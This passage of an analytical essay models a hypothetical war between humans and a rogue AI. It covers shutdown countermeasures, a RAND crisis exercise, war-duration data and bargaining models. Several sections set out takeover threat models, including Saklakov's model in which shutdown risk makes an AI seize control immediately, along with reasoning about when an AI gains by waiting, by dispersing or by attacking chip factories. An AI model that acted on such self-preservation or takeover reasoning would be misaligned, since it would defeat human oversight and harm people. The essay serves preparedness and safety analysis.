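Vermeer still considers this the most promising of the three options, though highly speculative. The hunter AI could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing capacity on machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. That advantage is large if one company's models turn hostile and everyone else keeps control of their chips, but it disappears if the AI side already holds most of the data centres.

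He suggests that governments could combine the measures, starting with the hunter AI, then restricting the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The hunter comes first because it needs working networks to reach its targets. He doubts that even this combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should plan together in advance and prioritize prevention.

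### Working out whom to fight

All of these measures depend on people knowing that they are fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, "Robot Insurgency", in which the players didn't know this at first. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. Current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top posts, filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The players acted as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security.

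In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

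The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China while working closely with it. Wrongly blaming China for an AI's attack could greatly help the AI side, since the two countries might fight each other near the factories that make most of the world's advanced processors.

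Whoever was responsible, the players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a selective shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or what to unplug first. Many of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation they would need. Some players wanted physical off switches in case the AI had taken over the software.

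They also lacked experts who could analyse a hostile model quickly, since most of those people work for private companies. Other gaps included:

- communications that would still be trustworthy if the AI had got into the phone networks
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a way to counterattack against the AI
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

In two of the runs, players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

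Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. The researchers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise provides little evidence of how likely it is, but better evidence of how unprepared experienced officials felt. Other researchers have also found a lack of preparation. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argued for comprehensive emergency plans, and Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

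### What a shutdown costs people

The two sides share power lines, networks and data centres, so most ways of limiting how many copies the AI can run also slow the replacement of human losses. There may still be willing recruits, but an army can't easily train, feed and move them during a blackout.

The earlier model of attrition can show when the exchange is worth it. An AI side that copies almost instantly stays at its ceiling, Kₘ. Suppose a measure cuts that ceiling by a fraction a and the human replacement speed, ρₙ, by a fraction h. The human force then settles at

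n = Kₙ − (αₘKₘ ÷ ρₙ) × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − h)

People gain if a is larger than h. A measure that takes away half of the AI's hardware is therefore worth using if it slows people's replacement by less than half. If the measure also reduces the human ceiling, Kₙ, by a fraction c, the ceiling becomes Kₙ × (1 − c), and the AI has to lose more for people to gain.

The table uses the earlier example in which the human force settles at 50. The percentages are invented, because nobody has measured what a shutdown would do to either side.

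| Measure | AI ceiling | Human replacement speed | Human ceiling | Human force settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 50 |
| Cutting power to the AI's own sites | −50% | −5% | unchanged | 74 |
| Regional blackout | −50% | −50% | unchanged | 50 |
| Long internet shutdown | −30% | −60% | unchanged | 12.5 |
| Widespread damage to infrastructure | −50% | −20% | −20% | 49 |

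The first measure is much better than the blackout because it hits the AI's hardware and little else. It suits a large data centre with its own power connection, but not a small one on the same supply as a hospital. Dispersal helps the AI side because people have to find more sites and can less easily cut each one off without harming themselves.

A measure that does people more harm than good against a weaker AI can be worth taking against a stronger one. With the more effective AI from the earlier example, the human force falls toward zero if people do nothing. The widespread damage in the last row would leave it at 5, which is terrible but not extinction. With the internet shutdown, the force would still collapse, and sooner than if people did nothing. This fits Vermeer's view that the most destructive options make sense only when the alternative is losing the government or humanity, and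 only if they hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to respond.

If people still run the AI's power stations and repair its machines, a measure that leaves those workers without food or electricity will eventually make the AI lose hardware too. Vermeer's hypothetical AI doesn't need human workers, so his doubts apply more strongly to a later period than to today. Harming both sides still wouldn't be a victory for people, and the workers would suffer long before the chips wore out.

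Preparation could change the result more than a better weapon would. If hospitals, food suppliers and the army had backups that let them work without the internet, the shutdown in the table might cut people's replacement speed by 20% instead of 60%. The human force would then settle at 56 instead of 12.5, and the effect on the AI would be the same. Gruetzemacher's framework includes resilience alongside containing and neutralising the AI, and the RAND players asked for the same kinds of backup.

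The exchange of losses would favour people most at the beginning, while the AI runs at a few known sites and its owner can switch them off. Shutting it down on a false alarm would then mean some lost work and annoyed customers. Waiting for certainty would avoid that disruption, but if the AI spreads in the meantime, people may have to choose between leaving it running and cutting off their own power and communications.

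## How long a contest would last

The length of a war affects whether losses can add up and whether either side can replace them. A chip industry that can replace half the world's AI hardware in seven months is no help in a war that ends in two weeks. Nobody has fought a war against AI, so the nearest evidence comes from wars between people.

### Human wars

Half of the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 ended within 139 days, according to freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), which used Correlates of War data. The mean was 408 days because a few wars went on for years. Honduras and El Salvador fought for four days in 1969, while the main phase of the Vietnam War lasted 3,734 days. Wars did not clearly get longer or shorter over this period.

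The article estimated how long the war with Iran, in which Iran hit the AWS data centres, would last. The war had then gone on for 74 days. About a third of past wars ended sooner than that. Of those that reached day 74, half were over by day 261, with an 80% range from 95 to 1,752 days. A typical war lasts 139 days, but one that is still going after 74 days typically lasts another 187.

Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, looked for what makes some wars longer than others. Factors such as strategy, terrain and military capabilities mattered more than the type of government. Mobilisation and strategic surprise had little effect on average, which is some evidence against expecting a surprise attack to finish a war quickly. (It is weak evidence about an attacker far more capable than its victim, because human history has few of those.)

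They also found that how long a war has already lasted doesn't change its chance of ending soon, once they controlled for the other factors. This is compatible with the rise from 139 days to 187. Wars with conditions that favour a quick end are over first, so those still going after 74 days are mostly wars with conditions that favour a longer one.

Researchers disagree about how well the length of a particular war can be predicted. *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) compares the end of a war to the decay of a radioactive atom and concludes that all attempts at prediction will fail. As evidence, it cites an average error of a factor of 3.3 in Bennett and Stam's best model. At that error, the model might forecast 3 years or 33 for a ten-year war. But a later article, *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, corrected mistakes in the published accuracy figures and found that the model beats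 a naive guess by a significant margin.

The radioactive comparison has problems of its own. The 2025 paper gives wars between 1480 and 1941 a half-life of 1.25 years, but the curve it fits to them doesn't have that half-life. On that curve, the share of wars that are over by time t is

1 − (1 + t/τ) × e^(−t/τ), with τ = 1.8 years

which is only 15% after 1.25 years and reaches half after about three. A smooth curve for all wars also doesn't show that individual wars are unpredictable. Human lifespans follow a smooth curve too, and doctors can still tell that smokers will tend to die younger.

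Civil wars usually last much longer than wars between states. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Only 13 of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted at least three years. A conflict with AI might be more like a civil war, because the AI's servers would be in the same countries as its opponents, and often in the same cities.

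### Why resupply prolongs a war

In Bellany's equations, two armies that can both resupply tend to settle into a balance. He therefore regarded stalemate as the default in modern war, and thought this was why the major wars of the 20th century tended to last longer than at least one side had expected.

Voevodsky's data came from the American Civil War, the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. As *War Duration* explains, he found that a country's strength in the field, S, followed

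S = S∞ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where S∞ is the level at which the force eventually settles and τ measures how long the build-up takes. A force reaches 63% of its final level after a time τ and 95% after 3τ. The final level was at least ten times the starting one, so most of the strength in these wars arrived after they had begun. In Bellany's version with two equal sides, τ is 1 ÷ (ρ + α), or about 1.3 years with his estimates for the Western Front.

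The Falklands War of 1982, by contrast, lasted less than three months. Britain and Argentina both had very little capacity to resupply, partly because of geography. Replacement that slow fails the stability test in Bellany's equations, so any small lead grows until one side has lost.

If stalemate is normal, most wars must end for some reason other than victory in battle. Bellany suggested that one side usually finds the stalemate unbearable before the other does, especially if it has limited aims and little tolerance for casualties. Attacks on supplies can also break a stalemate, and he saw the 1999 Kosovo war as a case where such attacks made victory in battle unnecessary.

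An AI side that copies itself almost instantly easily passes the stability test, so copying favours a long war provided both sides can survive. But if the AI side can't get new chips during the fighting and people can't train new soldiers, both have to fight with what they had at the start, as the Falklands forces did.

The AI side also has an advantage early on, because people need months to mobilise. In the earlier example of near-instant copying, the human force settles at 50 units. If it starts at only 10, it reaches about 12 units after two weeks, 30 after seven months and 46 after two years, so people would fight a short war with only part of the strength they could eventually raise.

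### Why the two sides might fight at all

War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle they should prefer a deal. This is the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein (2025) applies to AI of roughly human ability in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* He leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than people, because it would have little to lose by fighting and no need to bargain. Goldstein's analysis therefore mostly excludes the sudden strike that Bostrom described.

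Suppose people and AI are dividing a fixed amount of resources. If they go to war, each has a 50% chance of winning, the war destroys 20% of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original resources, on average from fighting. Any agreement that gives the AI more than 40% but less than 60% would leave both sides better off than that.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI will never be more than an obedient tool, and therefore that humans are certain to win. In the example, they would then demand at least 80%, while the AI still wants 40%. These shares add up to at least 120%, so no split can satisfy both sides.

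He gives several reasons to expect disagreements of this kind. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of winning a war. There is no record of earlier wars between people and AI, and AI may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training. Some weapons that kill people wouldn't damage a server. Each side would also have reason to bluff, and the other would find its claims unusually hard to test.

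### Growing power and the choice of moment

A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds, because the stronger side of the future can't promise today to go on respecting it. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will jump from 50% to 80% next year and stay there. From then on, it could demand 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of each year's resources, which leaves people with 36%. If people fight now, they can expect 40% a year. Powell shows that a patient side in this position will fight if

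shift in the odds × (1 − d) > d

where d is the share that war destroys. With d at 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. A rise to only 70% would leave people with 44% a year, so they would keep the peace.

People would have to be very patient to choose to fight. The AI could offer them everything this year to make up for how little they would get in later years. In the example, they would refuse and fight only if they valued next year at more than about 94% of this one.

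The same rise of 30 points would be much less dangerous if it took ten years, because no single year would bring a large enough shift and the AI side would have time to compensate people. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability, including those that might come from AI improving itself. The slow rise still wouldn't be a good result for people, who would end up with 36% after gradually conceding the rest.

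Some of the obvious compromises would shift the odds in every later dispute. The AI side would be weaker if it agreed to an off switch, and people would be weaker if they let it improve itself. Goldstein thinks such issues would be especially hard to settle.

The side losing ground therefore gains by acting early, while the rising side gains by waiting. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it expected its position to worsen if it waited. However, the rising side might anticipate such an attack and strike first.

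Time could favor people once fighting started, even though they are usually thought to lose ground as AI improves. An AI side without chip factories would have a shrinking stock of hardware, while people could add to theirs every month. Such an AI would have good reason to delay the war as long as possible and then try to win it quickly. People would have good reason to confront it early and to be able to hold out.

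If striking first gave a large advantage, both sides would hurry to do it. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of everything, the peace breaks down if attacking, rather than being attacked, adds more than d ÷ (1 − d) to a side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of everything, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

### How the cause affects the length

Wars that begin with a misjudgement tend to be short. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, studied wars between states over two centuries and found that leaders who expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly, at fairly low cost, and then negotiate. Countries that go to war to prevent their own decline tend to have more ambitious aims and stick to them even when the fighting goes badly. *Logics of War* explains the difference by arguing that fighting can show who is stronger but doesn't necessarily make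 either side's promises more believable.

A war that people started because they underestimated AI might therefore end within months, while one they started because they feared what AI would become could last for years. Powell's evidence from civil wars supports this. After a few years of fighting, rebels and governments usually understand each other's strength well, so mistaken beliefs can't explain why they keep fighting.

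That learning might work less well against AI. If the AI side replaced its model partway through the war, some of what people had learned about their opponent would be out of date. Slantchev (2004) notes in *How Initiators End Their Wars* that theories of how wars end predict that uncertainty makes wars longer and that the side that starts a war does worse the longer it lasts.

Goldstein also expects the two sides to have trouble keeping a war limited. Human enemies can often agree without talking to spare civilians or stop at a river, because both have civilians and territory to protect. AI may have neither. He illustrates the problem with a simple game:

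| | Opponent fights without limits | Opponent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You fight without limits | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You hold back | 0 | 0.4 |

The numbers are your own payoffs. Holding back is the better choice only if you think the opponent is at least 50% likely to do the same. People and AI would have no customs or past wars to go by, so either side could easily put the chance lower. They might then fight until one couldn't continue, even though both would have preferred a limited war and a settlement.

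### A model in which AI never waits

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a different conclusion about timing. In this model, an AI earns one unit of reward at every step while it runs, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It values each step at γ times the one before. It can also seize control, which costs C once and ends the risk of shutdown for good. Seizing control pays if

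C < γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is the value of running forever after a takeover, and the second is the value of cooperating until somebody turns it off. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the terms are 99 and 50.25, so the AI would accept a loss of up to 48.75 units to take over. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would accept a loss of only about 3.7 units.

In Saklakov's model, if the AI takes over at all, it does so on the first step. Saklakov explicitly assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that its cost never changes, so the AI gains nothing by waiting.

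If the AI can fail, the earlier case for waiting applies again. Suppose γ is still 0.99, p is still 1%, the cost is zero, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. The AI would then need at least a 51% chance of success to prefer fighting now to never fighting. If its chance is 60% today and will be 95% in ten steps, fighting now is worth 59 units and waiting ten steps to fight is worth 86, so it waits. If people raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% a step, waiting is worth only 36, so the AI attacks at once.

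Saklakov also argues that peace can't be stable unless the AI would lose by fighting, since people would otherwise shut it down first. But people in this model can only trust the AI or attack it, not offer it anything, and both sides know each other's incentives. Goldstein's approach allows for offers and incomplete knowledge, so it is better for judging whether a war would start. Saklakov's model better shows how strongly the fear of shutdown could push an AI towards conflict.

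### Two weeks, seven months and two years

The replacement times given earlier differ widely. The figure for moving weights is based on an 810-gigabyte model and a 10-gigabit-per-second link. On a 100-megabit-per-second household connection, the same transfer would take 18 hours.

| What a side has to replace | Time | Possible in 2 weeks? | In 7 months? | In 2 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A running instance, on idle chips | 11 seconds to 5 minutes | yes | yes | yes |
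| A model's weights at another site | 11 minutes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chips in a working site, from stock | weeks to 3 months | rarely | yes | yes |
| An army formation, from available recruits | at least 6 months | no | barely | yes |
| A large data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | no | no | sometimes |
| An experienced squad leader | at least 3 years | no | no | no |
| A soldier, starting from birth | nearly two decades | no | no | no |

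A resource's replacement rate matters only if the contest lasts longer than replacement takes. Almost any war would last long enough to replace a lost AI instance, but only a longer one would last long enough to make new chips.

In late 2025, factories were making 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, and the existing stock was 20 million. The next table shows how many chips that rate would add if every factory kept working. The last column shows how many more copies each chip could run if software kept improving threefold a year.

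| Length of war | New H100-equivalents | Share of the original stock | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.7 million | 3.5% | 1.04 times as many |
| Seven months | 10.5 million | 53% | 1.9 times as many |
| Two years | 36 million | 180% | 9 times as many |

The percentages would be slightly lower with the late-2026 figures for output and stock.

In a two-week war, new production would matter little. Even a side that received every new chip would gain less than 4%, so the result would depend on the hardware, soldiers and off switches that existed on the first day. A contest could be this short if an AI company caught a weak attempt and shut down a few sites, or if a far more capable AI struck successfully. A large advantage for the attacker could also shorten it. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) argues that such an advantage makes wars likely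 but also quicker and smaller. Two weeks would still be unusually short by human standards, since even the Falklands War lasted more than ten.

Judging by past wars, a war that isn't settled in the first weeks would last about seven months. By then, the factories could have replaced half the original stock, and people's first newly trained formations would be ready. For the war to last that long, both sides would have to survive the opening attacks, and the AI would have to hold enough sites to keep fighting. The war would be most likely to end around then if it had begun with a mistake about the odds, because months of fighting would have corrected the mistake. Much would depend on who controlled the chip factories and how badly they were damaged. If only a tenth of output survived, the factories would replace about 5% of the stock in seven months, and the war would be much more like the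 two-week case.

The outcome of a two-year contest would depend mainly on chip production. A side that lost all its chips could end up with nearly twice the world's original stock if it held the factories and could keep operating in the meantime. If output also kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have more than five times the original stock. Software improvements could matter even more, but only for a side that could spare chips for research.

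A long war requires that both sides can resupply, or that the AI side is so dispersed that people can't find all of it. The AI side would also need people or robots to run its factories, or it would steadily weaken relative to the human side. Fear of AI's future power could keep the two sides from settling. Trager expects the longest and most destructive wars when the attacker has a moderate advantage, large enough to make attacking tempting but too small to win decisively.

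Some replacements would arrive sooner than the table implies, because any war would begin with chips in warehouses, recruits halfway through training and data centres close to completion. Slow replacement can also affect decisions before it produces anything. An AI side that expected people to outproduce it within two years would have a reason to seek a settlement or attack the factories in the first week.
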